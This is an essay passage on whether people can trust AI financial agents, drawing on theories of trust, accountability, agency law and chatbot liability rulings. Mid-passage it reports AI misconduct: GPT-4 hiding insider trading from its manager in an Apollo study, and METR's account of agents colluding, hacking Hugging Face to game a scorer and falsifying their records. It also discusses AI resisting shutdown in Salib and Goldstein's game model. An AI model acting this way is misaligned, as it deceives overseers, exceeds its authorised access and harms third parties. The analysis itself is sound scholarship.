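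|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model on financial tasks and disclose the faults it finds | Hide evidence that the model misreads account numbers |
| App company | Limit what the agent can do alone, describe it honestly and choose suppliers with care | Advertise safety checks that it does not run |
| Data connector | Pass on her data and instructions unaltered, and only for the purposes she agreed to | Sell her spending records |
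| Bank | Hold her money safely and query payments that look wrong | Ignore signs of fraud because investigating costs money |

She may also trust regulators to inspect these companies and act on complaints. It is unclear whether any of the companies would put her interests ahead of its own, since they all earn money from the arrangement.

Maria may never have heard of the model developer or the data connector, and neither has promised her anything, but she may still be able to trust them. On Hawley's commitment account, the commitment need not be made to the truster, so Maria could trust the developer to keep its commitments to the app company, provided she knows they exist. If she does not, her trust in the developer is diffuse at best.

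She also has to assess only two of the four companies herself. The app company chose the developer and the connector, so she can trust it to have chosen well, as a patient trusts a hospital to buy sound equipment. But the app company and her bank did not choose each other, so she has to judge both. Among other things, she trusts the bank to protect her from the agent's mistakes.

Suppose Maria's property tax payment goes to the wrong account. The model may have misread a digit on the bill, or the app company may have let the agent pay a new recipient without asking her. The connector may have supplied outdated details, or the bank may have failed to notice that the name and account did not match. These failures would all look the same on her screen, and more than one could have happened.

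The derivative view implies that the payment could go wrong without anyone letting Maria down. If the developer tested the model thoroughly and published its error rate, and the other three companies took every reasonable precaution, a misread digit is bad luck. If the app company knew the error rate and removed the confirmation step because customers found it annoying, then the company let her down, although the model made the same mistake. Who has to refund the money is a separate question. To decide whether to keep trusting the app company, Maria would need to find out why the agent did not ask her to confirm the payment.

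## Must the trusted party have interests?

Each of the four companies behind Maria's agent earns money from the arrangement and so could lose something by treating her badly, but the agent itself earns nothing. This may count against trusting it, if people can trust only a party that has its own reason to treat them well. It may also be an advantage, since an agent with no use for Maria's money has no reason to steal it. Both arguments depend on what "interest" means, and the word has at least three senses.

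### Three senses of "interest"

Something has interests in the sense of welfare if its life can go better or worse for it, as a dog's can. It has goals if it selects actions because they tend to bring about some result, as a chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate. It is sensitive to incentives if the prospect of a reward or penalty changes what it does.

A newborn has welfare, but nobody could deter it with a fine. A chess program pursues checkmate, but threatening to delete it would not change its next move. A company responds to fines, although few people think it can suffer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions the view, held by some philosophers, that a being's welfare depends on how far it achieves its goals. On that view, even the chess program might have a little welfare, which many people would take as a reason to reject the view.

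The word "reward" is confusing when applied to a language model. During training, developers adjust the model so that its outputs score higher, and these scores are the rewards that shape its behaviour. After training, a good answer usually brings the model no further reward. If Maria offers her chatbot a $100 tip, the model processes the offer as more text. It may produce a better answer, but it neither gains nor misses the $100. So the fact that rewards shaped a model does not show that the prospect of a loss will restrain it.

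The arguments about trust need different senses of the word:

| Argument | Welfare | Goals | Sensitivity to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan: nothing matters to a machine, so it cannot care about Maria | Required, or something close to it | Not enough | Not enough |
| Hardin: a trustworthy party wants the relationship to continue | Not required | Required | Required |
| An agent has no temptation to cheat | Irrelevant | It must have none that conflict with Maria's | Not required |
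| Enforceable rights would make cooperation with AI stable | Not required | Required | Required |

### Encapsulated interest as a repeated game

Hardin uses the term "encapsulated interest" for counting someone's interests among one's own in order to keep a relationship going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the idea may explain trust between people who can predict little about each other's motives except where their self-interest lies. Maria and her adviser could easily be in that position.

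A simple calculation shows how the wish to keep a client can restrain someone. Suppose the adviser charges 1% a year, which is $2,000 on Maria's $200,000, and that she will leave if he cheats her. He values each year's fee at 0.9 of the fee a year earlier, partly because he would rather have money sooner and partly because she might leave anyway. The 0.9 is his discount factor. He collects this year's fee whatever he does, so what he stands to lose is the value of all the later ones:

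$$2{,}000 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 2{,}000 \times \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 18{,}000$$

If he made $15,000 by selling her an unsuitable product, he would lose more than he gained, so that amount does not tempt him, but $25,000 does.

The result depends on these assumptions. If Maria has only a 50% chance of discovering the fraud, his expected loss is $9,000, and $15,000 becomes tempting. If he plans to retire after five more years, his remaining fees are worth only about $7,400 to him now. But if cheating Maria also meant losing a second client of the same size, he would lose $36,000, and even $25,000 would not be enough to tempt him.

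For Hardin, an adviser who has encapsulated Maria's interests asks what would be good for her, because that is how he keeps clients. He does not work out the value of her fees before each decision. But if his concern for her comes from wanting the relationship to last, a large enough gain could still outweigh it. Maria should then trust him to review her funds but not to make decisions where he could gain $25,000 at her expense. An adviser who would refuse the $25,000 seems more trustworthy, and his future fees cannot explain why he would refuse.

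### What the software would lose

Now suppose Maria uses the AI agent and pays $20 a month for it. If she cancels, the provider loses $240 a year, which is worth $2,160 by the same formula. The provider could take the adviser's place in the calculation, but it has much less to lose if one customer leaves.

The model has even less at stake. It may be serving thousands of other people at once, and Maria's departure changes nothing for it. It would have an interest in Hardin's sense only if it had the goal of keeping her as a customer and acted on it. Developers could produce such a goal, perhaps unintentionally, by training a chatbot to maximise subscription renewals. The chatbot might then behave very much like someone who wants a relationship to last, without feeling anything.

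But it would have a reason to serve Maria's interests only where they affect whether she renews. If she renews because the app reassures her, the chatbot might play down a bad quarter.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod makes a similar objection to Hardin with the example of a sexist employer. He treats his female employees reasonably well because he wants to keep them around as the subjects of his sexual fantasies. Unlike Nancy Potter's employer, who feared legal sanctions, he wants the relationships themselves to continue. The women have an interest in his not objectifying them, but he can ignore it as long as they never find out. McLeod thinks Hardin would have to call this employer trustworthy, but that his motive for treating the women well means he is not. She concludes that the encapsulated-interest account seems to describe only reliability.

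A defender of Hardin could reply that the women can trust this employer to pay them on time but not to respect them. That reply accounts for the interest he neglects, but it doesn't answer McLeod's objection to his motive. McLeod points out that the women would call the employer untrustworthy if they knew his main reason for employing them. Maria already knows that her adviser wants to keep earning his fee, and this need not trouble her, but she would probably be troubled to learn that a chatbot chose its words to make her renew. McLeod's objection is therefore stronger against the chatbot than against an ordinary adviser who works for money.

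### Nothing to lose and nothing to gain

If the agent does not have the goal of keeping Maria as a client, her threat to leave cannot restrain it. The adviser could lose $18,000 by cheating her, but the agent has nothing to lose. People have good reason to be careful with someone in that position. A builder who is bankrupt and about to leave the country, for example, can take a deposit without worrying about a lawsuit.

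But the builder is dangerous because he still wants the money. The adviser needs the restraint of $18,000 in future fees only because the $15,000 tempts him. An agent has no debts or expensive habits and cannot enjoy a commission. A calculator has nothing to lose either, and nobody worries that it will cheat. If the agent is like the calculator, Maria does not need a hold over it.

This reply is right about greed, but an agent with no desire for money can still have goals that conflict with Maria's. Suppose she tells it to pay her $1,500 a month without putting her savings at risk. That is $18,000 a year, or 9% of her $200,000, far more than she could expect from safe investments. If training has made the agent pursue targets very hard, it might buy risky funds and describe them as safe, or pay her out of her own capital and report the payments as income. Either action would bring it closer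 to its target, though it gains nothing for itself. "Temptation" here means only that the agent's goal favours something Maria would forbid, not that the agent feels torn.

### The investment game

Hardin's account suggests that people behave well when they want a relationship to continue. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe tested what happens when it won't. Each of 32 senders had $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous receiver in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. The receiver then decided how much of the tripled money to send back, and the game ended.

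A receiver who cares only about money sends nothing back, so a sender who expects this keeps her $10. But both can do better if she trusts him. If she sends all $10, he gets $30, and if he returns half, she ends up with $15 and he keeps $15.

Thirty of the 32 senders sent money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so the average sender lost 50 cents by trusting. But the receivers still returned nearly a third of what they could have kept. They had no future dealings to protect, so the repeated game cannot explain why they returned it. Fairness and gratitude are more likely explanations, and they suggest that trustworthy behaviour does not require a stake in the future, although the average loss shows that senders could not rely on it.

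Researchers have since run versions of the game with an AI system as the receiver. Everett and colleagues warn that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, which makes it doubtful that the game measures the same thing. We learn something about a person who returns $15 out of $30 because she could have spent that money, whereas an AI system that does the same gives up nothing it could have used. A language model may also have been trained on descriptions of the game and repeat what people usually do.

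The amount people send is no easier to interpret. One sender might give the AI all $10 because she thinks it has no use for money and will return most of it. Another might send nothing because she suspects the company behind the AI keeps whatever it does not return. The experimenter would record complete trust in the first case and none in the second, even though the senders may differ only in their beliefs about where the money goes.

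Experimenters could reduce this problem by telling every sender where the remaining money goes. They could also include a version in which a random draw returns the same amounts with the same probabilities, much as Bohnet and Zeckhauser did in their betrayal experiment. To give the AI something to lose, they could instruct it to maximise a score that falls whenever it returns money. If it still returned a fair share, it would be acting against a goal, which is closer to what the human receivers did.

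### How agents behave when cheating would help

Experimenters can also test the claim that an agent has no temptation, by giving it a goal that is easier to reach by breaking a rule. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did this in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). They had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary company that badly needed better results. The model received a tip about a merger, although it had been told that the company disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it bought the shares and hid its real reason from its manager, even though it had no bonus to earn. But this was a simulation of one model, now long out of date, and the researchers had written the pressure into the story.

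An incident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence because it caused real harm. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, contacted one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

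Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the automatic scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97. This was the main motive for around 60%, while roughly 30% mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR also found a wish to help other agents in 21. None of the seven kinds of motive on its list is a desire for money.

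The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another held back from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried. In at least 96 of the transcripts, the agent falsified records of its own actions. The falsifications METR saw were all small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

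The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They were trying to get past this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing in order to get information for the others, so the selfish pursuit of their own scores does not fully explain their behavior. One agent that had plenty of its budget left, but thought its own chances were already ruined, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

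METR's findings warrant caution. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not check in detail how motives were classified, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The main model was an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent, and its task in the test was to break into software, so Maria's agent could be very different.

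The incident still refutes the general claim that a party with no money at stake has no temptation. The narrower claim that an agent lacks an adviser's temptations remains plausible. Maria should therefore worry less about what the agent might want for itself and more about what it does when it can't reach its target. She could tell it that if safe investments won't produce $1,500 a month, it should say so and pay her less. That would give the agent an honest way to finish the task, though it might still not take it.

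### Giving an AI system something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving AI systems a stake in cooperating with people. Their proposal is for future systems of roughly human ability that reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. The argument depends on how these systems behave in pursuit of their goals, not on whether they are conscious. Salib and Goldstein say today's systems are too weak to be humanity's rivals, because people can turn them off.

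Under current law, an AI system is the property of a company, which may delete or retrain it if its goals are not the ones the company wants. A capable system would then have a reason to resist, since it could not achieve its goals after a shutdown. People, knowing this, would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs, where a human "attack" includes shutting the system down or retraining it:

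| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

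A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only under some assumptions. Suppose that under this law an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the people who use it get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth only 3,999 in the original table, people have less to share. The AI must get at least 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, which leaves people at most 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep respecting a right that requires them to give something up.

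Salib and Goldstein think the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm would work better, because trade benefits both sides. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without enforceable contracts, either could take what the other provides and give nothing in return, getting 5 and leaving the other with 0. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both prefer to keep the bargain. An AI system might agree to develop a cancer cure in return for computing power. Over many such trades, each side would come to gain more from the other's survival than from its destruction. A court could also take property away from an AI that owned it.

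This would give the AI something like the adviser's $18,000 in future fees. But Salib and Goldstein aim at peace, and the AI could keep the peace without caring about anyone. McLeod could call such an AI reliable but not trustworthy.

Adding gains from trade to Salib and Goldstein's payoffs can make peace stable once both sides expect it, but it does not create that expectation. Suppose future trade adds 4,000 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it to 7,000. Attacking a peaceful partner for 5,000 then yields less than keeping the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their results depend on the payoffs they assume and that other games might describe the situation.

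People may also have nothing worth selling to a very capable AI. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better than people at every task might hire them because its time would be too valuable to spend on lesser work, just as a surgeon might employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does. Trade could therefore continue, but the AI might still gain more by taking what it wants by force. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful systems might neither need nor fear people.

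Another worry is that an AI could use its rights to gain power and so become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because the incentives to keep the peace would be strong. Their argument depends on their estimate of how much continued trade would be worth to the AI.

Courts also need to know whose property to take, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that this could be a problem. Salib and Goldstein propose treating copies of a system as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had many different tasks, formed a group within hours, and sometimes gave up their own chances to help it. Fining one of them might not have deterred it or the others. Money also wouldn't matter to an agent whose only aim was to pass a test, unless money could help it pass. Property rights give a system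 something to lose only if it has lasting goals that require resources.

### What would settle the question

Experiments cannot settle whether trust requires the trusted party to care. If it does, we would also need to know whether machines can have welfare. Salib and Goldstein point out that philosophers disagree about what makes a being's welfare matter morally and that scientists have several competing theories of consciousness. Maria does not need these answers to find out whether anything like Hardin's mechanism restrains her agent, or whether the agent is free of temptation.

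Researchers could give copies of the same agent the same client, a target they cannot reach honestly, and an opportunity to break one of the client's rules. They would tell some copies that the client will cancel if she finds out, and others that she has already decided to leave. If both groups broke the rule equally often, the prospect of losing the client would not be restraining them. The researchers could then give new copies a target they can reach honestly. If far fewer of these broke the rule, the unreachable target had tempted the earlier copies to break it.

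Researchers could test Salib and Goldstein's proposal by giving the agent its own balance to spend on later tasks and taking the balance away if it broke the rule. The proposal would gain support if this reduced cheating even when the agent did not need the balance for its current task.

An agent might also follow the client's rule in every version, even when cheating would help it reach its target and had no downside for it. It would then resemble the adviser who turns down $25,000, and Hardin's account could not explain why either behaved well.

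## Must the trusted party be accountable?

An agent that followed Maria's rules even when it could gain by cheating could still make mistakes. If it sent her property tax to the wrong account, she would want someone to explain what happened and refund her money. RedMonk's *ianal agent edition* (2024) reproduces a maxim attributed to a 1970s IBM presentation: a computer can never be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision. If the maxim is right, it may also be a reason not to trust a computer with $200,000.

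### Three senses of accountability

People use "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it. Three senses matter most for trust. Suppose a human adviser had misdirected Maria's tax payment. He is answerable if he has to explain and defend what he did when she asks. He is liable if he has to compensate her for her loss. He is open to sanction if someone can penalise him, for example by taking away his licence.

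An adviser can be accountable in one sense but not in others. If he has no money, he may explain everything and lose his licence but repay nothing. His insurer may have to pay Maria even though it has done nothing it needs to explain. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, and those who failed could face trial, exile or death, but none of this compensated anyone. Cranefield and Oren report that the researcher Fox calls accountability "soft" when people can only demand answers, and "hard" when they can also impose sanctions or obtain compensation.

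### Trusting people who will never have to answer

Suppose a dying woman asks her brother to burn her diaries without reading them. She can trust him to do it even though nobody else knows the diaries exist and he will not have to answer to anyone after she dies.

Suppose Maria gives a friend $3,000 in cash to take to her son. The friend has no savings, so he could not repay her if he lost it. That gives her a reason to worry about the money, but she can still trust him.

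Finally, suppose Maria's train is about to leave and she asks a stranger on the platform to post a stamped letter for her. She doesn't know his name and will never see him again, so she could not penalise him for throwing the letter away. People trust strangers like this fairly often. Senders in the investment game could not penalise the anonymous receivers either, but the receivers still returned some of the money.

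These cases show that we can trust people whom no one can hold to account. McLeod writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that trust matters especially when "no outside force compels" the other person to help. But the trusted person in each case could still owe something. If the brother reads the diaries, he wrongs his sister and owes her an explanation, even though she can never demand it. The friend owes Maria $3,000 whether or not he can pay it, and the stranger would deserve blame even though he will never receive it.

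A defender of accountability can therefore say that trust requires only a party who can owe an explanation or deserve blame. The penniless friend meets this condition, but a calculator does not. Maria's agent meets it only if it can have obligations to her, and what it does is not enough to show that it can.

### O'Neill on accountability and trust

If Maria could enforce accountability perfectly, she might not need trust. O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures, that people with guarantees or proofs do not need to trust. In practice, no guarantee is complete. Auditors check accounts and examiners check students, but someone has to trust the auditors and examiners.

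She also argued that the wrong kind of accountability can damage trust. British public services had adopted targets, league tables and detailed record-keeping, which left doctors less time for patients and teachers less time for pupils. The targets also rewarded bad choices. A hospital could shorten its waiting list by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones, and a school could improve its results by choosing an exam board with easier papers. People then criticised these professionals for responding to incentives the system had forced on them.

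The same thing could happen to Maria's adviser. If a regulator judged him by the number of risk warnings his clients had signed, he might spend his meeting with her collecting signatures and never learn that she needs a new roof.

O'Neill's examples of perverse incentives are more convincing than her evidence that accountability has reduced trust overall. She notes that reports of mistrust grew in the years when the new controls spread. But she also argues that such reports are weak evidence, because people who tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants still want operations and get cross when hospitals delay them. She does not contradict herself, because she is judging the reforms by their supporters' own standard, but growing reports of mistrust cannot show that the controls caused a real loss of trust. Cranefield and Oren cite contrary research, in which accountability increases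 trust by improving an organisation's performance and signalling its competence.

O'Neill wanted what she called intelligent accountability, in which professionals explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge their work. She thought publishing more information would not help people who could not check it. An app that sent Maria a 60-page log of her agent's actions every week would be very transparent, but she would probably learn more if an expert with no stake in the company read a sample of the logs and told her about any problems.

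### Condition, evidence or substitute

Philosophers of trust give accountability different roles, and some give it none.

| Role of accountability | Who gives it this role | What follows for Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| A condition of trust | Ryan, when he describes the normative account | She cannot trust the agent unless it is something people can rightly blame |
| Evidence that trust is safe | Risk-assessment theorists, and defenders of the view that trust in machines is trust in people | A provider that accepts liability gives her a reason to trust it |
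| A substitute for trust | O'Neill on guarantees, and Loi and colleagues on monitoring | The more that refunds and checks protect her, the less she needs to trust |
| No essential role | Nguyen | She trusts the agent if she has stopped questioning it |

The first three roles are compatible if each belongs to a different part of accountability. The cases of the diaries, the cash and the letter suggest that one kind of trust requires a party who can owe an explanation, even if no one can force them to give it. Willingness to face scrutiny is evidence of trustworthiness, because an honest adviser loses less than a dishonest one by opening his files to an auditor. Enforcement is a substitute for trust, since a client with a full refund guarantee has little need to trust the adviser.

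As scrutiny increases, evidence can become a substitute for trust. If the auditor looks at a few of the adviser's files each year, Maria still has to trust the adviser with the rest. If the auditor checks every trade before it goes through, she is mostly trusting the auditor. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in the other direction, with people depending less on accountability mechanisms the more they trust an agent.

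### The responsibility gap

Accountability is harder to arrange when nobody seems to be responsible. Andreas Matthias, whose argument about learning machines Ryan rejected, called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who were trying to surrender, it would be unfair to blame either its programmers or the officer who deployed it, and impossible to punish the weapon itself because a machine cannot suffer.

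For an agent that handles money, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning agent sometimes causes harm that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The agent itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such agents cause.

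Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines, so it would have to face the responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in its first premise, where "control" and "foresee" can each have two meanings. Mo and colleagues distinguish a culpability standard from a negligence standard. Under the culpability standard, people are responsible only if they chose freely and actually knew the relevant facts. Nobody at the app company knew that the agent was about to misdirect Maria's tax payment, so nobody is responsible in that sense. Under the negligence standard, people are responsible if they caused the damage and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence. A dog's owner can be responsible in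 this sense without knowing which neighbour the dog will bite. Similarly, the company could not predict that the agent would misdirect Maria's payment, but it could easily predict that an agent which pays thousands of bills would sometimes pay the wrong account.

This reply closes much of the gap, but it doesn't cover harm that careful people could not have foreseen. For that harm, it matters which sense of accountability is meant. Compensation is the easiest to arrange, because a law can make the provider pay whether or not it was careless. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An app company could similarly promise to refund every mistaken payment.

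Agreeing to pay for harm does not make anyone blameworthy, though. John Danaher described in 2016 a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot has done but nobody deserves the punishment. Some philosophers deny that this is a new problem. Nobody deserves punishment when lightning burns down a house, and people do not usually call that a failure of accountability. The comparison is imperfect, because a company chose to release the agent and earns money from it. That is a good reason to make the company pay, but not to punish it if it took every reasonable precaution.

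A gap in answerability may be the hardest to fill. The company can refund Maria on the day of the mistake without knowing why the agent made it.

### What a penalty has to cost

Suppose the app company earns $40 each time its agent steers a client into a worse fund, and regulators detect one case in ten. A company that cares only about money will not cheat if the gain $g$ is less than the chance of detection $p$ times the penalty $F$:

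$$g < p \times F$$

With these numbers, 0.1 × F must be more than $40, so the penalty F must exceed $400. F covers everything the company loses when regulators catch it, including any refund. If the company only has to return the $40, it expects to lose $4 per case and keep $36.

Using software to cheat can make detection more likely, since the same program deals with every client. Suppose it steers 50 clients, each case independently has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, and a single discovery leads regulators to examine all 50. The chance that no case comes to light is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the company gains $2,000 in total, a total penalty of about $2,010, or about $40 per client, is enough to deter it.

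But the company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose instead that it steers 10,000 clients and gains $400,000, and that regulators have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the whole scheme. The penalty would have to exceed $4 million to deter it. If the company has only $1 million, its expected loss is at most $100,000, and cheating pays. Regulators could require it to carry insurance, or they could raise the chance of detection. If they discovered such schemes half the time, a penalty just above $800,000 would be enough.

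A solvent company is a good target for penalties because it can estimate the odds of a penalty, has money to lose and will probably still exist when the fine is due. It can also change what its agent does. A model has no money to pay a fine. As with Maria's threat to cancel, a threat to delete the model would deter it only if avoiding deletion served its goals. The session in which the model steers Maria may also end long before anyone notices.

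Retraining the model afterwards might stop it from steering other clients. But this would be more like repairing faulty brakes than punishing a driver, because retraining could work even if the model had never feared it.

The same inequality applies during training, even if the model feels no fear. Suppose steering a client adds 40 points to the model's score and checks detect it one time in ten. If the deduction for each detection is less than 400 points, steering still raises the average score, so training tends to reinforce it. A larger deduction would discourage steering, but training may also reward methods that the checks miss. If the detection rate fell to one in 20, the deduction would have to exceed 800 points to discourage steering.

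Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to prioritise tasks it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. That may be true of agents designed to weigh sanctions, but it is doubtful for agents based on language models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check and tried to fool it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. For now, it makes more sense to penalise the company and leave it to control its model.

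### Software in the law of agency

Legal responsibility for what software does also falls mostly on a person or company. In American law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. DeMott, who was the reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential statement of the common law on the subject, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. It is not a person who can hold legal rights and have obligations, so it is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or fax machine.

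This affects liability when the program does something unexpected. An employer may escape liability for harm an employee causes while on a personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. According to DeMott, a malfunctioning program is not like that employee, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction. She notes that maritime law sometimes makes ships themselves liable, but in agency law even a ship is only an instrument.

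*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to be under someone's control. An earlier version of Kolt's article, also called *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under the common law. It also mentions scholars who would treat a computer like a human agent when people use it in the same way, and suggests the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as software becomes more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, such as exceeding one's authority, rather than apply it directly.

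Treating software as a tool does not always protect Maria, because she uses the agent too. If she asks it to buy 100 shares and it buys 1,000, the seller could argue that she made the purchase with a faulty tool. Separate rules cover mistaken payments from bank accounts.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

With the chatbot, the company is more clearly the user. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but the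 airline refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

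The decision rested on Air Canada's carelessness, so it does not show that companies must pay for everything their chatbots say. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. Nobody established what kind of chatbot Air Canada used. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal discussion list, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially.

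The award compensated Moffatt but did not punish the airline. If a company misled ten passengers in the same way and only one claimed a refund, it would pay out $650.88 and keep about $5,858 from the other nine. Nothing suggests that Air Canada misled anyone deliberately, but awards of this size would do little to deter a company that wanted to.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode's incorrect* reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked the publishers to scams, although none of the cited pages did so. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, reasoning that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the cited websites had never made the claims. The court thus avoided a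 gap in liability without deciding whether anyone had foreseen the false statements.

Google also argued that users could check the links. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that the court rejected this defence, much as the Canadian tribunal had. Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors* reports that Google said it planned to appeal.

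In July 2026, Google also failed to end a defamation suit over false AI statements about Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the case will continue, so the court has not yet decided whether Google is liable. The rulings so far favour the view in the headline of PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) that companies own what their chatbots say, but a small-claims decision, a temporary injunction and an unfinished lawsuit do not establish a settled rule.

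### Agents that give an account of themselves

Cranefield and Oren describe three prerequisites that the computer scientist Michael Winikoff proposed for trusting autonomous systems. The first is a social framework for recourse, which would give Maria some way to seek a remedy. The second is that the system can explain decisions that harm its user. The third is verification and validation, to provide assurance that the system has certain key properties.

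Only the explanation has to come from the machine. The company, a court or an insurer can provide the remedy, and engineers can do the testing. A system could therefore meet all three prerequisites without being liable or open to sanction itself.

Cranefield and Oren go further than Winikoff. They want software agents both to account for their own actions and to demand accounts from others. The process has three phases. The agent reports what it did, the other party questions it, and that party then judges the conduct and may choose a remedy. The remedy may be to correct the error, compensate someone, impose a sanction or prevent the problem from recurring.

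They illustrate the proposal with a fictional earthquake. A delivery robot changes its route to make way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, while injured people get worse. When the human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map, it replies that its rules allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and orders more frequent mapping, postponing maintenance checks on the mapping drones to make this possible. A few days later several of these drones fail, and her supervisor finds that she never consulted a technician. The example is useful because it makes the human accountable too.

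It also makes the robot's part look easy, because the robot has a written rule that it can quote and the operator can change. Maria's agent may have some rules of this kind, such as a limit on payments to new recipients, but it probably has no written rule for reading a blurred digit on a tax bill. Cranefield and Oren leave open which records an agent should keep and how much of them to include in an account. They also ask how to stop agents from excusing every failure as bad luck. Human institutions handle this by appealing to best practice. For instance, a city may build drains for a storm that comes once in 20 years but not for one that comes once in a century.

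Suppose the agent tells Maria, "I misread the account number because the scan was blurred." It is answerable in a thin sense, since it responds when she asks for an explanation. But the explanation may be a plausible story it composed afterwards. Accurate records would help, but they would not be enough to make the agent answerable, just as a flight recorder is not answerable for the crash it records.

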